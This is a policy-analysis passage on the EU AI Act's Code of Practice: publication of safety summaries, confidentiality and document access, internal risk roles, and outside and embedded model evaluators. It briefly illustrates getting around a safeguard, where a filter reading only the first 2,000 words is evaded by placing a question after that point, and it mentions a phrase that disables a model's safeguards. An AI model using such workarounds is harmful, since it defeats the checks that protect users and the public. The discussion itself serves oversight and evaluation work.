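Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material to keep safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information.

The drafters began with a stronger commitment. Under the December 2024 draft, signatories would have agreed "at a minimum" to publish their Framework and their Model Reports, or similar documents such as system cards, in which companies describe a model's tests and safeguards. This was meant to help the public and outside researchers understand the risks, partly because the science of assessing them was so young. Companies could have withheld commercial information only if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate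 to the benefit for society. The draft also proposed a target of publishing each Model Report within five days of the model's release. These terms were already a concession to providers, who had complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

The next version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), made publication conditional, proposing that signatories publish information "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". It also removed the performance indicators, including the five-day target. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates this draft to 11 March 2025 and highlights changes to transparency.

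Critics objected at once. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that companies would have to disclose only their "contact details". That was, and still is, a fair description of the rules on model documentation, but the safety section kept its conditional duty to publish. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the platform where developers share open models, warned that weaker transparency was a concern for smaller actors. A university laboratory that cannot afford its own large-scale tests, for example, relies on what the big companies disclose. ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI* reports that several campaign groups accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies, while the companies still found the draft too restrictive.

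The final Code kept the condition and requires only a summary. It also dropped the comparison between commercial harm and public benefit, so a company can remove sensitive commercial information without showing that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit. It sets no deadline for publication. It is slightly broader than the March draft in that it requires publication if this is necessary either to assess or to mitigate risk.

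The final version also sets minimum contents for the summary of a Model Report: high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results, the safeguards and the security measures. These do not include the company's reasons for accepting the risk. A fair summary ought to include those reasons, since they are the main point of the report, but a company could leave them out and still argue that it had met the minimum. This is a serious omission because the public has a strong claim to know why the company accepted the risk.

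How much Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish depends on how "necessary" is read. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. On a narrow reading, it could almost always decide against publication, because its own staff, outside testers and the AI Office can assess the model without the public's help. On a wider reading, publication is necessary whenever independent researchers are likely to catch mistakes that these assessors would miss.

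The wider reading fits the text better. Measure 10.2 exempts models that are no more dangerous than ones already considered safe, and this exemption would be almost pointless if publication were rarely necessary for other models. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding what models do. Even so, a company that published nothing would have an arguable defence. The public has no right to ask for its reasons, but the AI Office could, because a decision not to publish seems to be one of the key decisions that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to track.

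### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

To use the exemption, a company compares its new model with a reference model that it knows well and has no reason to consider unacceptably risky. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment and have a Model Report on file with the AI Office. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different route to harm, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company can ignore minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

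This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, where another summary would add little. It should rarely apply to a new flagship, which a company normally builds to outperform its last one. But the company doesn't need to have published anything about the reference model, so if that model dates from early 2025, the public may have no safety summary for either.

Measure 10.2 also leaves open whether the new model must match the reference model on every risk. The Code defines similarity separately for each risk, and its exemption from six-monthly updates applies only if a model is similar "for each identified systemic risk", but Measure 10.2 lacks those words. A company could therefore claim that a model no more dangerous for cyberattacks needs no public summary, even if it is more dangerous for biological weapons. That reading would defeat the measure's purpose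 and probably fail, but the AI Office could rule it out with one sentence of guidance.

### Does the Act require publication?

The Act contains no express duty to publish safety information about a systemic-risk model. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and that might sometimes require telling the public. If a company discovered that criminals were using its model to break into hospital networks in a new way, a public warning might be the only quick way to reach every hospital.

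Measure 10.2 is oddly worded, probably because a code that shows companies how to comply with the Act has little room to add duties that the Act lacks. The drafters therefore tied publication to the existing duties to assess and mitigate risk. The providers had a reasonable legal point when they objected to routine publication, though whether the legislators should have required it is a separate question. A company can comply with Article 55 without telling the public anything about a model's safety, unless publication is needed to deal with a particular risk.

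### A summary checked against the full report

In the imagined biological weapons test from the previous section, volunteers scored 32% with the model and 25% without it, a gain of seven percentage points. Suppose the company's Framework sets the limit at a gain of ten points, leaving a margin of three. In a published summary, the company says that the model gave "a small advantage, within our limits" and that the company filters dangerous requests and monitors use. The table compares this summary with the Model Report.

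| Measure | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, the model | Architecture, training, versions, uses and system prompt | Missing |
| 7.2, reasons for release | The ten-point limit, the margin and how the company decided | An assertion that the result is within limits |
| 7.3, evidence and safeguards | Both scores, the test method, sample answers, and all safeguards with their limits | "A small advantage" and two safeguards |
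| 7.4, outside reports | Available reports, or the reason there are none | Missing |
| 7.5, wider changes in risk | Any relevant technical developments | Missing |

This summary arguably meets the minimum in Measure 10.2 for this risk, but an outside expert could not use it to check the company's conclusion. The expert would need to know how many attempts the volunteers made. For two groups of the same size, statisticians estimate the uncertainty in the difference between their success rates with the standard error:

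√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n is the number of attempts in each group. With 200 attempts per group, the standard error is √[(0.32 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 200], or about 4.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so the model's true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point loss to a 16-point gain. The test would not show whether the model was within the ten-point limit.

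With 2,000 attempts per group, the range narrows to between 4.2 and 9.8 points, and the company's conclusion looks much better supported. But the calculation treats every attempt as independent. If each volunteer made several attempts, the true range would probably be wider and might cross the limit.

The AI Office can do this calculation from the Model Report. If the company's public summary also included the two scores, the numbers of volunteers and attempts, and the limit, anyone who knows basic statistics could do it too.

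### What companies publish in practice

Companies can publish more than the Code requires. OpenAI runs a Deployment Safety Hub, where it posts system cards and information about safety evaluations. In May 2026 it also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess, along with security, incidents, advice from outside experts and updates to the framework itself. Because it also addresses the California law, its publication does not show that OpenAI thinks the Code requires it to publish the framework.

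OpenAI describes this as a public document that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. That approach also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A separate document for the public can be easier to follow than one for engineers, but OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether the AI Office receives the same text or a fuller one. If the AI Office receives a fuller one, outsiders cannot tell how much the public version leaves out.

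*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' practices to the safety and security measures in the Code. Such comparisons are valuable because the Code gives outsiders a common list for reading documents that companies write differently. A public document can show that a company has promised to run a test before release. To find out whether the company ran the test properly, outsiders need the results and some account of the method, which the Code guarantees only to the AI Office.

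### Who has signed the safety chapter

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the Code's first signatories when the Commission announced them in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It did not explain the lower number, so the public cannot tell from the list whether any company withdrew. Many of the 21 are small firms that may have no systemic-risk model, and the safety chapter does not affect firms without one.

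Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It has therefore accepted Measure 10.2 but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on documentation and copyright. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list of signatories. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, though the Code had been open for signature for more than a year.

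A company that has not signed the Code must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55 for its systemic-risk model. Until a harmonised European standard is available, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are good enough. The company would need evidence that it tests its models, reduces the risks, reports serious incidents and protects the models against theft. This evidence would have to be comparable to a Framework or Model Report, though the Act does not prescribe either document. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories more predictability, because it would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the Code.

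A company that refuses to sign may therefore face more questions from the AI Office, but it has to tell the public less. It must still publish the summary of training content. Because it has made no commitment under Measure 10.2, it has to publish safety information only if it cannot otherwise meet its duties under Article 55.

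## What may be kept secret, and who decides?

Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission to respect the confidentiality of whatever a provider sends to the AI Office, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. Article 53(7), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies this rule to documents that authorities obtain from providers of general-purpose models, "including trade secrets". Article 55(3) does the same for systemic-risk models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to it.

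But Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those written by companies. How much of a Model Report an outsider could read depends on how the two laws interact.

### What Article 78 protects

*Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to handle information "in accordance with Union or national law" and in a way that protects intellectual property and trade secrets, the effective implementation of the Act (including inspections and investigations), public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The list is not exhaustive, but a passage in a Model Report that affects none of these interests has a weak claim to secrecy. Union law also includes Regulation 1049/2001, which governs public access to Commission documents.

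Trade secrets are not protected in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism, revealing wrongdoing in the public interest and protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises. These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require the Commission to publish anything. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities can still issue warnings, and people must still give information when criminal law requires it. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it.

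The Act also requires authorities to delete the data they have collected once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Regulation 1049/2001 gives access only to documents that an institution holds, so a researcher who asks for the 2026 Model Reports in 2035 might find that the Commission no longer has them.

The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities as the reason for Article 78's confidentiality rules. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the article as structurally imbalanced and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The text already points towards such access for general-purpose models. Margoni and King call its confidentiality "reactive", meaning that it limits what an authority may pass on but does not release the provider from its duty to hand over information. The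 Commission may request only strictly necessary data, so a provider could contest a broad request, but it cannot refuse a proper one merely because the answer contains a trade secret.

### How strong the reasons for secrecy are

Companies and officials usually defend secrecy by arguing that rivals or attackers could exploit the information, or that publication could spoil an investigation. The strength of each argument depends on the document.

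Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps on its holder's part. An unpublished training method could easily qualify, since a rival could copy it. A risk estimate is a much weaker candidate. In the imagined biological weapons test, knowing the company's ten-point limit and seven-point result would not help a rival build a better model. Losing customers over a bad result would be a real commercial harm, as the company might argue, but it would come from customers learning the truth about the product rather than from a competitor taking the company's know-how.

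Article 78 also mentions "confidential business information", and a provider could try to apply that phrase to almost anything. Margoni and King argue that it should cover only information that meets the definition of a trade secret. They cite a survey of national court decisions in which judges routinely rejected vague claims, such as that "everything discussed" was secret. Marking every page of a Model Report "confidential" is therefore weak evidence that its contents qualify.

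Security is a better reason for withholding detail, especially about safeguards. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model has a filter for questions about viruses. But if the report adds that the filter reads only the first 2,000 words of a request, the attacker can put the question after that point.

Secrecy during an investigation keeps the provider from learning what the AI Office suspects and what it will ask next, and it protects the people who have given the office information. These reasons apply less to a Model Report, because the provider wrote it and already knows what it says. The AI Office could still argue that publishing the report would expose its staff to outside pressure before they had reached a view, though that argument normally weakens once the case ends.

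Reports of serious incidents are the hardest to classify because all three reasons for secrecy can apply for a time. If a user has found a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, publishing the report early would reveal the phrase to everyone else. Once the provider has fixed the flaw, the main reason for secrecy no longer applies, and there is reason to withhold only personal details and perhaps some of the technical explanation.

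| Information | Trade secrecy | Risk of helping attackers | Protecting an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Weak | Weak for the estimate, stronger for the scenario behind it | Weak, unless the estimate is in dispute |
| Test result | Weak for the score, stronger for a new test method | Weak for the score, strong for the tasks | Moderate while the AI Office is checking it |
| Safeguard description | Moderate if the technique is new | Strong for detail, weak for the safeguard's existence | Usually weak |
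| Incident report | Weak, except for technical causes | Strong until the provider fixes the flaw | Strong at first, then fading |

### How to ask for a Model Report

Any EU citizen, EU resident or organisation registered in the EU can apply to the Commission in writing for a document. Applicants must identify the document clearly, such as the Model Report for a particular model, but don't have to explain why they want it. The Commission has 15 working days to answer after registering the request, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It consults the provider unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The provider can object, but the Commission makes the decision.

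If the Commission refuses, the journalist has 15 working days to send a "confirmatory application", which asks it to reconsider. The same time limits apply again, so the Commission can take up to 60 working days, or about three months, across the two stages. If it never answers the confirmatory application, its silence legally counts as a refusal, which she can challenge.

The Commission could rely on several exceptions in Article 4 of the Regulation. The exceptions for public security and privacy contain no public interest test, so if publication would undermine public security, the Commission must refuse, however much the public would benefit. The exceptions for commercial interests and investigations do not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The commercial exception is wider than the definition of a trade secret, so the company's fear of losing customers might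 give the Commission some reason to refuse.

The difference gives the Commission a reason to invoke security wherever it can. The courts have been fairly willing to accept that argument. Frontex, the EU's border agency, withheld 73 documents about an aerial operation from the sea-rescue group Sea-Watch, which wanted to know whether the authorities had unlawfully turned migrants back. According to Agence Europe's *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access*, the General Court rejected most of Sea-Watch's arguments but annulled part of Frontex's refusal.

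Frontex also refused to release parts of the documents, because it thought redacting them would take too much work for what would be left. The Regulation normally requires an institution to release any part of a document that no exception covers. A Model Report should be easier to divide than surveillance photographs. The Commission could black out the architecture, the sample answers and the workings of the safeguards, and still release the overall test scores and the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

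The Commission might try to avoid examining each document by claiming a general presumption of secrecy. The Court of Justice allows this for whole categories of documents, such as those in merger and cartel cases, where special rules decide who can see the file. The Commission could make a similar argument about proceedings that may lead to a fine under the AI Act. The argument would be less convincing for a Model Report that a signatory routinely submits when it releases a model.

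After a second refusal, the journalist can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. A complaint is free and needs no lawyer, but the Ombudsman can only recommend that the Commission release the document. The court can annul the refusal, but she would need a lawyer and must normally sue within two months. Even if she won, the Commission could refuse again on better grounds.

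The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request* describes a recent complaint about similar documents. The Commission had refused to release a company's application for special status for a mining project, or its own assessment of the application, citing the company's commercial interests. Someone who asks for a Model Report and the AI Office's assessment of it should expect a similar first answer.

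Litigation can take so long that a model released when a case begins is obsolete years before the case ends. Several members of the European Parliament sued the Commission in 2021 for releasing its COVID-19 vaccine contracts only in part. They won in part before the EU General Court, whose *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2024) dealt with whether the risk to the manufacturers was foreseeable and "not purely hypothetical", and with the Commission's duty to give reasons. Agence Europe's *European Commission criticised for insufficient publication of information on contracts* reports that the Commission called this a problem of justification more than of content, while Tilly Metz, one of the members who sued, welcomed the demand for solid reasons. The Commission appealed, and the appeal was still pending in June 2026, when Rantos (2026) advised the Court of Justice on it in *Opinion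 of Advocate General Rantos*.

A request for the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires would be more likely to succeed. The usual exceptions to disclosure hardly apply to the list, and the Commission would find it awkward to reply that it does not exist.

### What counts as an overriding public interest

*Breyer v European Research Executive Agency* concerned access to documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested technology for border checks, including experimental AI software meant to detect lies from tiny movements in travellers' faces. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the agency for the project's documents and received only some of them. The General Court partly annulled the agency's refusal in 2021. Breyer appealed for wider access, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023.

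De Bandt's *Breyer Case* shows why the judgment is still useful to people seeking documents. The General Court had suggested that the public interest was protected because EU institutions and member states could ask for information about the project. The Court of Justice called this an error because information that officials receive in confidence does not reach the public. The General Court had also relied on the participants' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that a legal duty does not create a presumption of compliance, and cannot justify withholding documents that people need in order to check compliance.

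Both points apply closely to Model Reports. The Commission could not refuse access merely because the AI Office had already read the report, or because Article 55 obliges the provider to reduce risk. The corrections did not change the outcome of the case, however, because the Court treated the mistaken passages as additional to the reasoning that decided it. The Court also held that public funding for the project was too general a reason to override commercial interests. A journalist who argued only that AI safety matters to everyone would probably lose. She would do better to identify a specific doubt, such as a published claim that independent tests contradict, and explain how the report would resolve it.

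In its statement *EU*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expressed disappointment with the outcome and noted that the General Court had given weight to the early stage of the research. That reason would not help the provider of a model already on the market, but another part of *Breyer* might. The General Court thought that the project's own arrangements for publishing results met the scientific and media interest, and a provider could say the same of its public summary under Measure 10.2. That argument should fail if the summary leaves out the test scores and the reasons for accepting the risk.

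The Court was more favourable to disclosure in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, decided in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. Manufacturers can follow these technical documents to show that their products comply with EU law. The Commission withheld the standards to protect the commercial interests of the body that produces them. The Court annulled the refusal because such standards form part of EU law, and people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that affects them.

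A Model Report isn't law, so this reasoning does not easily apply to it. The reasoning fits the company's Framework slightly better, because the Framework contains the limits against which the AI Office can judge a signatory's conduct. But each company writes its own Framework, and following it does not create the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Once Europe has harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the ruling should allow the public to read the rules for testing a model, even if the results stay confidential.

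Medicines may be a closer comparison, since their makers also send a regulator long safety files. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* describes a request for technical data on the BioNTech vaccine, in which the company's commercial interests prevailed. It calls this outcome rare, and an appeal is pending. The case suggests that strong public interest in a product's safety will not automatically make a company disclose the details of how it makes the product. In a Model Report, the obvious equivalent of those details is training methods.

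### Who should judge a claim of secrecy

Margoni and King argue that a company should never make the final decision about what it may keep secret. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which a credit-scoring company withheld information from a person it had assessed. The Court of Justice held that the company must at least show the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. In *Antea Polska*, a case about public contracts, the Court likewise held that an authority must check a bidder's claim to secrecy. If the claim is sound, the authority should still disclose the essential content in neutral form where it can.

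Margoni and King use these cases to derive a procedure for the AI Act. Under this procedure, the provider has to prove that disclosure would reveal a genuine trade secret. The AI Office or another authority gives a reasoned decision, which a court can review, and the public still receives an intelligible general account. Margoni and King also propose a public register of anonymised decisions on secrecy, so that companies can see which claims fail.

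Their argument concerns the public summary of training content, so applying it to Model Reports takes a further step. Regulation 1049/2001 can provide it, because it makes access the rule and requires the institution to justify each refusal. The two judgments support this less directly, since the person in *CK* wanted information about her own assessment and bidders need information to challenge a contract, while a journalist has only the general right of access. But that weaker right is not a good reason to accept a company's claim unchecked.

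The Center for Data Innovation opposed giving the general public as much detail as a model card contains. It also warned that such disclosure would raise concerns about trade secrets, competition and "dual-use" capabilities, which serve both harmless and harmful ends, particularly if companies had to publish their training data. These are good reasons to withhold some details, but an authority could still check each claim to secrecy. The industry's better objection to such checks is that officials who misjudge a security risk cannot take back the information once it is released.

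The Commission already has a similar procedure for cases that may end in a fine. Under Article 9 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can require a company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document or passage, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least one week after notifying the company.

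These rules mainly serve an accused provider's right to defend itself. The provider can see the documents cited against it, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more, but this regulation gives journalists and victims no access to the file. The rules also do not apply to Model Reports submitted outside such proceedings. When someone requests a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission could ask for the same page-by-page justification, which would give it a much better basis for deciding what to release.

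Under Article 75d(4), added by the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments for the AI systems it supervises directly. It must give the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties, while respecting confidential information. Articles 91 to 94, which contain the Commission's main investigative and corrective powers over general-purpose models, impose no such duty, and neither does the implementing regulation. These provisions leave the Commission to choose whether to publish a decision about a model, and it must remove any secrets before doing so.

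## Who checks providers' safety claims, inside and outside the company?

Because most of a Model Report stays confidential, the public has to rely on people who can see the evidence and are free to disagree with the company. The Code expects providers to have such people on staff and to bring in others from outside.

### Inside the company

In Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. A company can divide them in its own way, but it is presumed to comply if it follows the pattern below.

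| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners manage risk and watching how they do it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
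| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors as appropriate |

In the imagined biological weapons test, the model raised volunteers' scores by seven percentage points, below the company's limit of ten. The head of research would be responsible for that risk and would probably want to release the model. The chief risk officer should tell the board committee that, with 200 attempts per group, the true gain could plausibly be as high as 16 points. The internal auditor would check whether the company had followed its own rules for such tests.

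Keeping the chief risk officer out of research and products is probably the most valuable part of this scheme, because that officer can object to a launch without delaying their own product. The separation is incomplete, since the risk officer and the executive in charge of research or products may answer to the same chief executive, and a late release costs the whole company money. Smaller companies can give oversight to one board member, and the Code does not repeat the separation rule for them.

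Measure 8.2 requires boards to make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs of one include staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys showing that they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against employees who inform the authorities. These are only examples, so a company can comply without running a survey.

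The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal study of how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. The study examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It also considers *effet utile*, a principle of EU law that favours the reading under which a rule works in practice. If a company's risk committee met once a year and never saw a test result, it might satisfy the literal wording of Measure 8.1, but *effet utile* would count against that reading.

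A signatory's Framework describes how the company divides responsibilities, and the AI Office sees this description in full. The company can leave it out of the Framework's public summary, because the Code sets no minimum contents for that summary. The public may therefore never learn who accepted the risk.

### Outside testers before release

Even honest staff can share the assumptions of the colleagues they check. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It must also know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

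The company has to give these evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a test of the normal one may show only that a filter blocks dangerous questions. If someone stole the model or got round the filter, the harm would depend on what the model can do without it. Evaluators should also receive earlier test results, engineering help and enough computing power to repeat their tests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

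The company cannot store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train the model to pass.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, the same concept that can excuse it from publishing a summary. The second is when it searches early for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not specify how much to allow. If the company in the imagined test raised its safety margin from three points to five for this reason, its seven-point result would no longer pass.

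To release a model on 6 September 2027, a company that followed both 20-day examples would have to open its call by 12 July, even if it signed contracts the day the call closed. A company that started its search in late August could not fairly claim that nobody was available.

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and ordinary academic research are both useful, but they mostly cover models that are already on sale, with the safeguards switched on. Providers might argue that they offer the same benefit, but a company can't learn from either, before release, what its model could do without those safeguards.

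Financial independence is harder to secure, because good tests are expensive and an evaluator has a reason to keep the provider happy if the provider pays for them. One fee probably doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent, but a firm that earns 80% of its income from one company would find it difficult to report that the company's new model is dangerous.

The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Commission says the aim is to communicate "(parts of)" the system, so outsiders may see only some of it. An evaluator's score and the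 reasons for it would help them most.

The same document links external evaluators to the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. So a company that has not signed the Code should also expect the AI Office to ask who outside the company has tested its model.

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether one company's model is safer than another's. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. It adds that the tests focus more on ordinary public releases than on "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's biological risk. Under such a programme, a university laboratory might get a version that answers questions the public version refuses.

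Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that someone has to decide what "safe" means, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers make many of these decisions, and she argues that nothing compels providers to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An outside evaluator could confirm the seven-point gain exactly and still have no say in whether ten points was a sensible limit.

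### Access after release

People find new uses for a model once it is on the market, so Measure 3.5 gives outsiders a continuing role. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written reasoning of both. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies here too.

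The company chooses the evaluators, but it has to publish its criteria for judging applications. A rejected applicant can at least compare the company's decision with those criteria, but the Code provides no appeal. The Code also leaves the company to judge how many evaluators are adequate.

Measure 3.5 also bars legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. For example, a company could not sue a virologist on its list or close her account for publishing unfavorable findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

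Under that procedure, the company can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If the virologist reported a flaw on Monday 4 October 2027, she could normally publish by 15 November. The company can insist on a longer delay only if "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Six weeks is usually a reasonable time to repair a filter. The exception is harder to judge, because the company makes the first assessment of how dangerous disclosure would be and has an obvious interest in the answer.

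Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker rights. Measure 7.4 lets them control the publication of their findings, but only within their confidentiality agreements, and Appendix 3.5 contains neither the ban on retaliation nor the 30-day limit. A contract could therefore stop an evaluator from publishing until long after the release, when the findings would matter less to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

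### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some providers have gone further than the Code requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations it had made agreements with: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or how they work internally.

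| Testers | Basis | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators before release | Appendix 3.5 of the Code | The model and related information, for about 20 business days or more | Evaluators decide, within confidentiality agreements |
| Evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Versions on the market and those with the fewest safeguards | Evaluators decide, after a delay of up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
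| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreement | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Besides testing the finished model, an evaluator inside the company can read internal documents, talk to the engineers and find out whether a troubling result in the first draft of a report is missing from the last. But the company grants this access by agreement, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. An evaluator who depends on continued access may also hesitate to offend the company. The Code's definition of independence covers money, operations and management, and it is unclear whether it also covers dependence on access.

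METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is an early test of how independent an outside evaluator can be. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Faster improvement matters for loss of control because it leaves a company less time to test each model and build safeguards for the next.

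Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere could also increase the risk, but it is also a good commercial reason. Readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered without seeing the evidence.

METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in a separate review, which said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the statement. The episode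 is decent evidence that METR could disagree with Anthropic in public, but outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

EU law does not settle who would see the missing passages. Under Measure 7.4, the AI Office receives outside reports from model evaluations under Appendix 3.5, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. A study of how fast a whole company is progressing may not count as a model evaluation. The Commission could still demand the information under its own powers.

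The AI Office has begun to consider rules for these arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". Its questions include who should grade the evaluators, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. They also include whether reports could indicate what a company has removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. A rule on that last point would be valuable and impose little burden. If METR could say whether its estimate depended on the redacted evidence, readers would know how much they were taking on trust.

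The European Commission also mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. An evaluator who works with the same engineers for two years may start to see the risks as they do, or hope for a job at their company.

### The EU's own experts

The scientific panel can act without a provider's invitation. Article 68 of the Act requires its members to be independent of AI providers and to publicly declare their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a qualified alert when it thinks a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class, or when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but the panel cannot order it to act.

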